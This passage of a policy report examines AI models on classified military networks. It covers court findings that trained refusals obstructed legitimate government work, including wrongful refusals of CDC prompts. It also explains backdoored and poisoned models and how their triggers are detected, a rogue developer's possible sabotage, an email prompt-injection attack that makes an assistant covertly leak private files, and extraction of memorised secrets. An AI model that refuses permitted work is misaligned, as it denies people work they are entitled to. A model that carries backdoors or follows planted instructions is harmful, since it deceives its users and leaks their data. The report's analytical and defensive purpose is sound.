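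Some of their models had no trigger word. They wrote critically about Elon Musk whenever he came up and normally about everything else. The success rate ranged from 55% to 100% across the six base models. A military version might play down the activities of a particular general or arms manufacturer. To find it, testers would have to think to ask about the right subject, because searching for odd strings of characters would not reveal it.

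A newer method can at least suggest where to look for a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was based on the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the fault, but a human tester who saw the list could try variations.

Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity and stop the model when a trigger appears. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, used this approach on models that switched language after a trigger, and identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. But the internal signals they used to detect the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching them off might not remove the fault.

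Even an accurate detector could raise far more false alarms than real ones, because triggers should be rare. Suppose analysts send 100,000 requests a day and five contain a trigger. If a detector catches nearly all of those five but also flags 1% of ordinary requests, someone would have to examine about 1,000 false alarms a day to find at most five real ones.

### The rogue developer

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, raised the possibility of sabotage on the All-In podcast in March 2026, during the department's dispute with Anthropic. He feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, train it to hallucinate on purpose, or instruct it not to follow instructions (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, 2026).

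The experiments make parts of this fear plausible. A developer with access to the training process has far more control than someone who can slip 250 documents into a dataset, and *Sleeper Agents* shows that people with such control can build a fault that survives standard safety training. The trigger could be a date or a place name that soldiers type themselves, so the developer would not have to send a signal to the classified network.

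Michael's other examples are less convincing as hidden attacks. If a model became useless for everyday military work, its users would notice. Telling a model to disobey usually means changing its instructions, which would require access to the system after delivery.

A secret fault would also be risky for the developer. The classified copy starts with the same weights as the commercial model, so any of its millions of civilian users might type the trigger by accident. The developer's colleagues might also find the poisoned examples before release. A version trained only for the military would have no public users who might expose the fault.

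There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic tried to sabotage a military model, and the risk of sabotage exists at every supplier. Michael's answer to depending on one company was to use several. Staff could then compare answers from different companies' models, which would help against sabotage by a single developer, but not if the department trained all of those models on the same poisoned archive.

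### What isolation can and can't keep out

Isolation makes poisoning harder. A hacker on the internet can't directly edit a training file on SIPRNet (the military's secret network), and an outside attacker usually can't test whether the fault works. But training requires regularly bringing reports, software and model files into the network, and a fault that makes a model give wrong answers can work without a connection back to the attacker.

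Isolation also depends on the network's own security, which has been disputed. At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to Gen. Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

On 23 June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which KIRO 7 carried as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together and that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

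Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stressed that the agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody had claimed an outsider broke in. Warner's statement is second-hand, and the official's relies on one anonymous person. The two accounts may also differ less than they seem to, because the official did not rule out that Mythos exploited some flaws later. Neither account gives the number of systems, the severity of the flaws or Mythos's initial access.

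If Mythos began inside the networks, the test shows little about whether an attacker could get in from the internet. It would be better evidence of what an insider, or malicious code someone carried in, might reach from there, including an archive of training data or a store of weights. Other tools may be able to do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity experts told the government in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

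The agencies can repair the flaws Mythos found, but it is not publicly known whether they have. They may also have had trouble repeating the test. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had lost access to Mythos during the government's dispute with Anthropic.

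## Who may change a deployed model, the supplier or the military?

Emil Michael also described his fear of a compromised model in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026. The Pentagon relied on this memorandum when it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the cases produced the best public evidence of who can change a model on a classified network.

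On that evidence, Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude after delivering it. Anthropic decides how to train a replacement, and the department and its contractors decide whether to install it. The two courts reached different results because they applied different laws. Neither decided who has the right to modify a model, so that still depends on contracts.

### What Anthropic can do after delivery

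The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The extent of the company's access became very important once the department claimed that Anthropic might enforce its views through the software.

Anthropic's part in the deployment ends once it gives the model to the department or a main contractor, according to a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector. Anthropic can't see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down. The deployed model is static, or frozen. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this technical account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) because the government had not rebutted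 it.

Anthropic can't update a deployed model unnoticed. A new version of Claude is a separately trained model that replaces the old one. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before they approve it for operations, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The commercial Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity and sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin therefore described the company's usage rules as a purely contractual limit, and Anthropic would probably never know if an officer broke them.

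Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the government controls the networks and could have disproved his account with a single log entry showing a remote login by the company. The government produced no such entry. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can read. His account is therefore fairly strong evidence about Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about the contractors that host Claude, who need some access to run it, and it doesn't cover models from OpenAI or xAI.

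### The government's case

Michael's memorandum claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. It also warned of "drift", in which the model would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Neither claim fits a static model that the supplier can't reach, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do it. (A frozen model can still become less accurate as the world changes, as Maven's detectors did, but that doesn't require any action by the supplier.)

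The government had a better argument about how the model behaves as delivered. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and nobody can list in advance everything a model will refuse. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that took the other case, held a hearing on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

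Testing only partly answers this concern. Suppose, for illustration, that a model wrongly refuses one legitimate request in every 1,000. If testers try 500 realistic prompts, there is about a 61% chance that they will see no wrongful refusals. Analysts who send 10,000 requests a day would get about ten of them daily. Most would only be a nuisance, because the analyst could reword the request, but a unit under attack might not have time to do that.

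The government did have a real example of wrongful refusals. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable there. The episode shows that trained refusals can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored to government users.

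The department could rely for years on a model that passed every test, but it would eventually want a more capable one. Anthropic trains each successor and can choose different refusals for it. In his later opinion, Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic can't change an installed copy, so any new manipulation would have to come in a successor.

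However, the department can test a successor and decline to install it. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defence software, not just Anthropic, could try to introduce unwanted functions through an update. In her view, the government's case against Anthropic was essentially about a loss of trust.

The government attributed that loss to Anthropic's criticism of the department's views on AI and to what Michael's memorandum called its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking privately to a contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,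 had told the department before it acted that the company did not object to that use.

Michael also said that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. His alarm is understandable, since a commander in the middle of an operation can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But the call would have been about permission under the contract, and would not have given Anthropic a way to change the model.

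Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, thought Lin had missed the main issue. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential product. This argument doesn't depend on anyone planning sabotage, and a similar one succeeded in Washington.

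### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
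| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The court upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that section 3252 is about covert acts, such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, so in her view it didn't qualify as an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

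The department's continued dealings with Anthropic made its fear of sabotage harder to believe. On 4 March, the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here". That spring, officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

Judge Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, which Judge Rao joined. They read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes a later Anthropic filing. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse something. Katsas accepted that the company's intentions might be "noble" but held that the law covers what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

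The majority also relied on past incidents in which Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

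Anthropic argued that the department could have used a milder remedy. The judges disagreed and accepted that the department could make a clean break instead of reviewing every system that used Claude, according to the National Law Review.

The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling, but the two courts seem to describe the technology differently. Lin found that Anthropic can't enforce its usage rules by technical means. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be right if Lin meant a model after delivery and Katsas meant its training beforehand. It is less clear how often Claude Gov, as opposed to the commercial model, would have refused the two uses Anthropic prohibited.

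Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The words "otherwise manipulate" come at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she argued that they cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Under the majority's reading, she warned, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation as a threat to national security. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the law's definition, which is evidently a slip.)

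Lawyers writing in the National Law Review went further, suggesting that the government could now designate a company because it can cut off customers who don't pay or send out software updates. The court didn't rule on either example. But the majority's definition would seem to cover the suppliers of the models that replaced Claude, because they also train their models to refuse some requests. The law allows but doesn't require the Secretary to exclude a supplier on this ground.

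The ruling may not last. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

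### What contracts let the operator change

Both rulings are about whether the Pentagon can exclude a supplier. If it keeps the supplier, the contract determines who may adjust the model and the software around it.

Google's April 2026 agreement with the department reportedly includes terms on adjusting the company's safety filters. If the terms require Google to make the changes when the department asks, Google will know what has changed and can test the result, but if the department can make them itself, Google may never find out. Turning off a filter doesn't change the model's training, so the model might still refuse to answer questions about explosives after an operator turned off the filter on them.

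When OpenAI announced its agreement in late February 2026, it said that it would retain discretion over its "safety stack", the protective software around the model, and that OpenAI staff with clearances would stay involved. If its role includes updating filters on a live classified system, OpenAI has a power that Anthropic swore it lacked, and the department accepted the kind of access that it said it feared from Anthropic.

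In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in his rival OpenAI's deal "safety theater", according to Lin's order. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business.

Anthropic's engineers have also reportedly adapted Mythos at the National Security Agency. Engineers working on site at an agency don't need a remote connection to change a model. If the report is right, Ramasamy's description of Claude Gov, in which Anthropic's role ends at delivery, doesn't apply to every Anthropic model the government uses.

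### The unauthorised change to Grok

The best-documented case of an improper change to a live commercial model comes from xAI, whose Grok models now run on classified networks. On 14 May 2025 Grok's public account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The next day xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change required Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, but did not name the person responsible.

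After one person got past its review and edited Grok's system prompt, xAI promised to publish the bot's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock. These details come from xAI's own account of an embarrassing failure, which doesn't explain why one person could get past the review. But the incident does show how little access this kind of change takes, since by xAI's account the person only had to edit text and did not need to retrain the model.

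The public noticed the edit to Grok's prompt within hours because anyone on X could see its strange replies. On a classified network, a similar edit could make a model play down reports about one militia. The answers would look normal, and the few people who saw them might have no reason to compare them. The operator couldn't publish the prompts but could show them to inspectors with the right clearances.

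Cutting off the supplier would not prevent this. In a deployment like Claude Gov's, Anthropic's employees can't edit the system prompt on the classified network, but someone at the contractor or in the department has to be able to. The litigation was mostly about what a hostile supplier might do, and little of it concerned the operator's own staff.

### Sabotage and repair

A supplier with no access to a model after delivery can no longer sabotage it, but also can't repair it. OpenAI could quickly withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users because it ran the service and could see how the model was behaving. Anthropic doesn't control the service that runs Claude Gov and can't see how the model behaves.

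Suppose analysts use a frozen model that sometimes misreads the dates in one kind of intercepted message. The supplier can't see their prompts, so someone in the department has to notice the pattern and report it. The messages may be too secret to attach to the report. Supplier employees with clearances could visit and look at them, and Anthropic has a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. If fixing the problem requires a new model, the supplier has to train and deliver it, and the department has to test it. In the meantime, the operator can add a warning about dates to the system prompt, or go back to an older version of the model if it kept one.

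Remote access would let the supplier make repairs much faster, but it would also create the route for sabotage that Michael described, and anyone who stole the supplier's login could use it too. The Claude Gov arrangement avoids this by having the supplier prepare a new model and the department decide whether to install it, but users may have to live with a known fault for weeks or months. The arrangement also doesn't protect against a fault that an insider planted during training, unless the department's tests happen to find it.

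If the department used open models, such as those Reflection builds, it could repair them itself, and no company could veto a use or delay a fix. But the department would need people who can retrain a large model without weakening the refusals the military wants to keep.

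## Who may use a model that was trained on secrets?

Anyone who retrains a model on military secrets must also decide who may use it. An administrator can restrict access to a single report on a server, but can't protect that report inside a model by locking part of the weights. Anyone who can question the model may therefore be able to extract anything it learned in training.

German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quoted Brian Raymond of Unstructured, a former CIA analyst, as saying that "compartmentalization goes out the window". In his example, an Iraq analyst has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask the model for the real names of every source in some Asian country. Raymond sells software that keeps documents out of training, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but university experiments support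 his basic point.

Aalok Mehta, the former AI policy lead, told MIT Technology Review that he considers leaks between military users a harder problem than leaks to the public internet. Engadget repeated his view. A classified network is already separate from the internet, so a secret in the model's weights cannot easily reach the public, but users of the same network are not separated from each other in this way.

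The department has not said publicly how it would control access to a model trained on classified data. The evidence on what could go wrong comes from civilian experiments.

### How much can users get back out?

Researchers distinguish memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode that passage, so that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to produce the passage in a reply. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly give a model 50 tokens (word fragments) from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. This test misses paraphrases, so it suits copyright disputes better than intelligence work, where a leaked fact does the same damage however it is worded.

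In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often a secret has to appear in fine-tuning data before someone can extract it. They trained adapters for four small open models on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing one to 50 times. They then gave each model the text just before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the reply.

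Models reproduced far more secrets when the training data repeated them. In a test that used the same 50 secrets at every repetition level, Google's Gemma-2-2B reproduced none after one appearance, 36% after five, 90% after ten and 98% after fifty. How many repetitions this took varied between models. In the main experiment, a Llama model reproduced 94.7% of the secrets that appeared 20 times, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced only 7.7%. VaultGemma, which Google had originally trained with a method that limits memorisation, still reproduced 45.8% of the secrets that appeared 50 times in the new data.

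This is a problem for an intelligence archive, because important facts tend to recur. A source's phone number might appear in the first report, a weekly summary and a dozen later requests. A contractor can delete identical copies before training, but the number will remain in documents that are worded differently.

The models had only 1 to 2 billion weights, and part of their fine-tuning trained them to pick out and repeat personal details, which may have made extraction easier. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025), by contrast, found that models fine-tuned with adapters were highly resistant to extraction. But the attacker in that study gave the model no context and only sampled its output. An insider who has read half of a report, or who knows the standard format, is in a much better position because they can type the opening and let the model continue.

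A model might answer correctly without leaking a secret, for example by naming the commander of a base because it learned the name from a newspaper. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends comparing the model's output with similar passages that were not in its training data, and claiming extraction only when the training passage is clearly more probable. Guessing can explain little of what Noor and colleagues found, because Gemma-2-2B produced none of the 50 repeated secrets when it had seen each only once.

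Users can also try more than once. If a model reveals a secret in 1% of its replies, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of exposing it and 300 attempts have about a 95% chance. An analyst with a simple script could make 300 attempts within an hour.

### Can training hide the secrets?

One defence is gradient clipping, which caps how far a single example can move the weights. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, clipping kept extraction from the Llama model near zero for secrets that appeared up to ten times, but the model still reproduced every secret that appeared 50 times. For Gemma-3-1B, clipping raised extraction at 50 appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%.

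Differential privacy adds random noise as well as clipping. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001, Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 tests, but the models got much worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding noise to clipping lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4%. VaultGemma's fell from 63.9% to 32.4%, about what guessing among three possible answers would achieve.

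The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the experimental result. With ε = 5, the multiplier for one record is about 148. For a secret with 50 copies, the exponent grows to 250 and the multiplier exceeds 10^108, so the guarantee gives no protection. The good result for repeated secrets was therefore shown only against the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack might succeed.

In *Position*, a 2025 paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues consider differential privacy unworkable for company secrets for much the same reason. A secret is often spread across many related records, and protecting them as a group would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

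Noor and colleagues tried three statistical scores to predict which secrets they could extract from a model, and none was reliable. The scores estimate how strongly a model has memorised a record or whether the record was in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score reached only 0.69. A tester therefore could not rely on these scores to identify the secrets at risk in advance and remove only those, so a security officer could know that a model had learned from an archive without knowing which names it would reveal.

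### No read up, no write down

The US military has had formal rules for controlling secrets on shared computers since the 1970s. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed them at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, for the Air Force. A person or program may not read information above its clearance ("no read up") or write information into a place with a lower classification ("no write down"). The second rule stops a program with access to top secret files from copying them into a folder that people with only a secret clearance can open.

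The rules also work with compartments. Each label then has a level and a set of compartments, and a user may read a file only if their level is at least as high as the file's and they belong to every compartment on its label.

Bell and LaPadula had files and programs in mind, but their rules extend naturally to training. A training program reads documents and writes weights, so the weights need a label that covers everything it read:

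label of the model = (highest level in the training data, all of its compartments together)

Suppose a contractor trains a model on a secret report from compartment A and a top secret report from compartment B. The model is then labelled top secret, with compartments A and B. An analyst with a top secret clearance who has access only to compartment A can't use it, because that would be reading up. Installing the model on SIPRNet would be writing down, since that network carries nothing above secret.

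The model's answers get the same label by default, even when the question has nothing to do with secrets. An analyst who uses the model to tidy up a paragraph can't paste the result into an ordinary secret report until an authorised person has reviewed it. This would make the model awkward for everyday writing, one of the main things people want language models for.

These rules protect only secrecy. They allow unclassified documents into a top secret training set, so an enemy's poisoned document could get in the same way.

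### Who is left after the permissions overlap?

Bhatt and colleagues state the same idea as a rule for fine-tuning. An organisation may give a fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the fine-tuning set. In symbols,

users of the model = R(d₁) ∩ R(d₂) ∩ … ∩ R(dₙ)

where R(d) is the group of people who may read document d, and ∩ keeps only the people who belong to every group.

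For example, an intelligence unit might have 38 people, with 30 cleared for compartment A, 20 cleared for compartment B, and 12 of those cleared for both. Only those 12 may use a model trained on both compartments, so the other 26 can't use it even though they are cleared to read some of the documents. If the unit trained a separate model for each compartment, all 38 could use at least one, but neither model would learn the connections between the two sets of reports, which may be what the unit wanted.

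With k compartments there are 2^k − 1 possible combinations, which is 3 for two compartments and 1,023 for ten. The unit's 38 people can have at most 38 different sets of permissions, so it would need at most 38 models. A large agency could still need hundreds.

Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the model that creates the most permitted pairs of person and document. If compartment A has 1,000 documents and B has 400, the choices are:

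| Training data | Users | Documents | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| B only | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |
| A and B | 12 | 1,400 | 16,800 |

By this measure the unit should train on A alone. But the measure treats all documents as equally useful, so a commander might reasonably prefer the third model if the 12 people are planning an operation. Finding the best combination also becomes very hard in a large organisation, so the researchers use a shortcut that starts from the access lists already attached to documents. Microsoft offers a version of this in its Copilot Tuning product.

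The logic of the rule is sound, although Microsoft has a product to sell. People who may already read every training document can't extract one they weren't allowed to see. But the rule is hard to apply because need to know usually changes with each task. An analyst may have a good reason to read any one of 10,000 reports without having a reason to read all of them. Permissions also change after training. If the owner of one report restricts it to five people, everyone else should lose access to the whole model under the rule.

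The rule may be too strict for some data. It treats a report that appears once in the training data the same as a phone number that appears 50 times, even though Noor and colleagues rarely extracted anything that appeared only once. An official could reasonably accept that risk for old maintenance records. Accepting it for the names of human sources would be reckless, because a single leak could get someone killed and a failed extraction test doesn't prove that a name is safe.

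### Keeping secrets outside the shared weights

Retrieval avoids most of the access problem because the secrets stay in documents. In German's example, an analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The software searches only a library of documents she is allowed to read, and deletes the exchange when the session ends. If she asks about secret sources in China, the system can't answer, because the documents aren't in her library and the model never trained on them.

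The software has to check the permissions of everyone who will see the answer. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which Bob sends Alice an email with hidden instructions. When Alice's AI assistant drafts a reply using her private files, the instructions make it encode some of the files' contents in innocent-looking text, which Bob then decodes. The attack could succeed even if a person reviewed both messages. To prevent it, the assistant should fetch only documents that both Alice and Bob may read. Similarly, an AI agent working on an analyst's behalf shouldn't be able to fetch anything the analyst can't.

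Bhatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can teach a model specialised knowledge more effectively than retrieval can, and that it shortens prompts, which makes each answer cheaper.

A military that wants those benefits could train one adapter per compartment and keep secrets out of the shared weights. AC-LoRA and Permissioned LLMs, two systems from 2025, use separate adapters for data with different permissions. An analyst who belongs to compartments A and B gets both adapters, so ten adapters could cover all 1,023 combinations of ten compartments. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, 1,023 full copies would take up about 143 terabytes. Ten adapters, each with 1% as many weights, would take up about 14 gigabytes in total.

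The protection is strong because an unattached adapter has no effect on the answer. But if one adapter is trained only on A's reports about a ship and another only on B's reports about its cargo, attaching both doesn't guarantee that the model will connect the two. Adapters can also interfere with each other. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also object that separate adapters are expensive to train and hard to update when permissions change.

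*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, which uses a secret key to select which adapter answers. In tests on company emails, court cases and business reviews, users with the right key got answers about as good as an unprotected model's, while users with a wrong key or none extracted much less personal information. The key doesn't control what an adapter has learned, so a legitimate user can still extract its secrets, and so can someone with a stolen key until the key is changed.

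### Controlling a model that contains everything

Other researchers have tried to put all the knowledge in one model and control what each user gets from it. Zhang and colleagues' method, AAAC, does this by steering the model's internal activity. They noticed that the same question produces different patterns of activity depending on the user's department. They calculated an average pattern for each department and measured how far each new question fell from the average for the user's own. The software answers normally when the distance is small and refuses when the distance is very large. For distances in between, it pushes the activity towards the pattern for the user's department and away from the others.

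AAAC was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using questions about five departments of a company. The attackers pretended to have a different role, and without protection about 90% of their attacks succeeded. Putting the access rules in the system prompt reduced this to 28–31%, and AAAC reduced it to 8–10%.

That is a big improvement, but it is far from safe enough for secrets. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 61% of the time. The main measure of violations counted restricted terms, so it could miss a secret expressed in other words. The researchers also did not train the models on the departments' data, so the test provides little evidence on whether steering can stop a model from revealing facts it has memorised. *Permit* (2026) proposes another way to steer a model according to the user's permissions.

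*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which control access through the weights themselves. A secret key lists which weights to swap with each other, affecting about 5% of the total. The model works like an ordinary public one until someone uses the key to swap those weights, which gives access to further knowledge.

El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with 180 million weights on 400 invented biographies, each with a person's age, profession, hobby and salary. The model recalled all 400 correctly with the key and none without it. A password typed into the prompt is much weaker, because earlier work showed that fine-tuning on a few examples can unlock the hidden behaviour without the password. The researchers report that their method resists this kind of attack.

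But the department couldn't add these tiers to a finished commercial model, because swapping weights in a model that wasn't trained for it destroys the model's abilities. A supplier would have to build the tiers in from the start, with a training overhead of about 5%. The largest model in the study had 650 million weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. The study also extended the method to nested tiers. These suit secret and top secret clearances better than they suit compartments, where one analyst may have access to compartments A and B and another to B and C.

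| Method | Guarantee | Main cost | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with permission checks | The model can't reveal a document it never received | Longer prompts, and sometimes less specialised knowledge | A hidden-instruction attack can succeed if the software doesn't check every recipient |
| One adapter per compartment | An adapter that isn't attached can't affect the answer | Separate training for each compartment | LOCKET sharply reduced leaks to users without the right key |
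| Steering (AAAC) | None | Answers take 10% to 25% longer | 8% to 10% of attacks succeeded |
| Keyed tiers | None if someone steals the key | The supplier must train the model for it from the start | 400 of 400 facts with the key, none without it, in a very small model |

Retrieval is the best choice on this evidence for documents with strict need-to-know limits. Adapters make sense when a stable group needs a model that has properly learned one compartment's material. Steering may be useful as an extra layer, but officials shouldn't rely on it to separate compartments.

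### When permitted facts add up to a secret

Even perfect permission checks can't stop a user from combining facts that they are allowed to see. In the earlier example of unit readiness, a model turns separate maintenance and supply records into an assessment of military weakness, even though access to each record would pass every check. People could always make such connections, but a model can search thousands of documents for them in minutes and may state the conclusion without being asked for it.

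US classification rules already let officials classify a collection of facts more highly than any one of them. This is hard to apply to an AI system because nobody can review every combination of documents in advance. A library of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three. The operator could instead check answers on particularly sensitive subjects, such as future operations, before users see them. But the filter or person doing the checking has to know what is secret, and so may need a higher clearance than the user.

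### Who decides what is secret?

All of these controls depend on correct labels, and the Pentagon is about to test whether AI can help assign them. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. The Air Force secretary has 180 days, until early April 2027, to begin a limited deployment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which are the first decisions that something is secret. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (24 November 2026) presented ACME as a way to manage a growing volume of classified material.

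Hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, and they often use outdated software. An Air Force notice from August attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to this process. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. It did not immediately tell reporters which models its AI pilot program would use, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

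Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce labelling errors and help information reach the people who need it. But he warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified facts.

No public test shows how accurate ACME is. The closest comparison is a small civilian system. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) describes an open model fine-tuned to sort documents into seven categories, such as medical, financial and confidential. It classified 95.0% of 1,000 documents correctly, while prompted commercial models scored between 75.4% and 79.9%. The open model had already scored 86.3% before fine-tuning, which suggests that the test's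 prompt or format may have put the commercial models at a disadvantage.

Those 1,000 documents were synthetic, and none of the test material was classified. Deciding whether a document is medical or financial is also much easier than deciding whether it belongs in compartment A. The 95% figure therefore probably overstates how well a similar system would do on military secrets. Even at that accuracy, a system that labelled the whole paper backlog page by page would mislabel about 7 million pages.

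If a secret training document has a label that is too low, the model would go to people who aren't cleared for it. If each document in a training set of 500 has a 0.5% chance of such a label, the chance that at least one is mislabelled this way is about 92%. A label that is too high shrinks the group of permitted users. If someone wrongly marks a single report as open to only four of the 12 people in the earlier example, the other eight lose access to the model.

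With retrieval, an official can correct a wrong label on a document and the software will apply the new one to the next question. But if a contractor has already trained a model on the document, correcting the label doesn't remove anything from the weights.

### When a secret gets into the weights by mistake

After an ordinary spillage, security staff find and delete the copies of the document and establish who saw them. If the document has spilled into a model's weights through training, there is no separate copy to delete. No such case on a classified network has been made public, so it is unknown how the department would handle one.

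The tempting solution is unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular material. In its simplest form, the training program reverses its usual step and increases the error on the unwanted document:

w_new = w_old + η∇L

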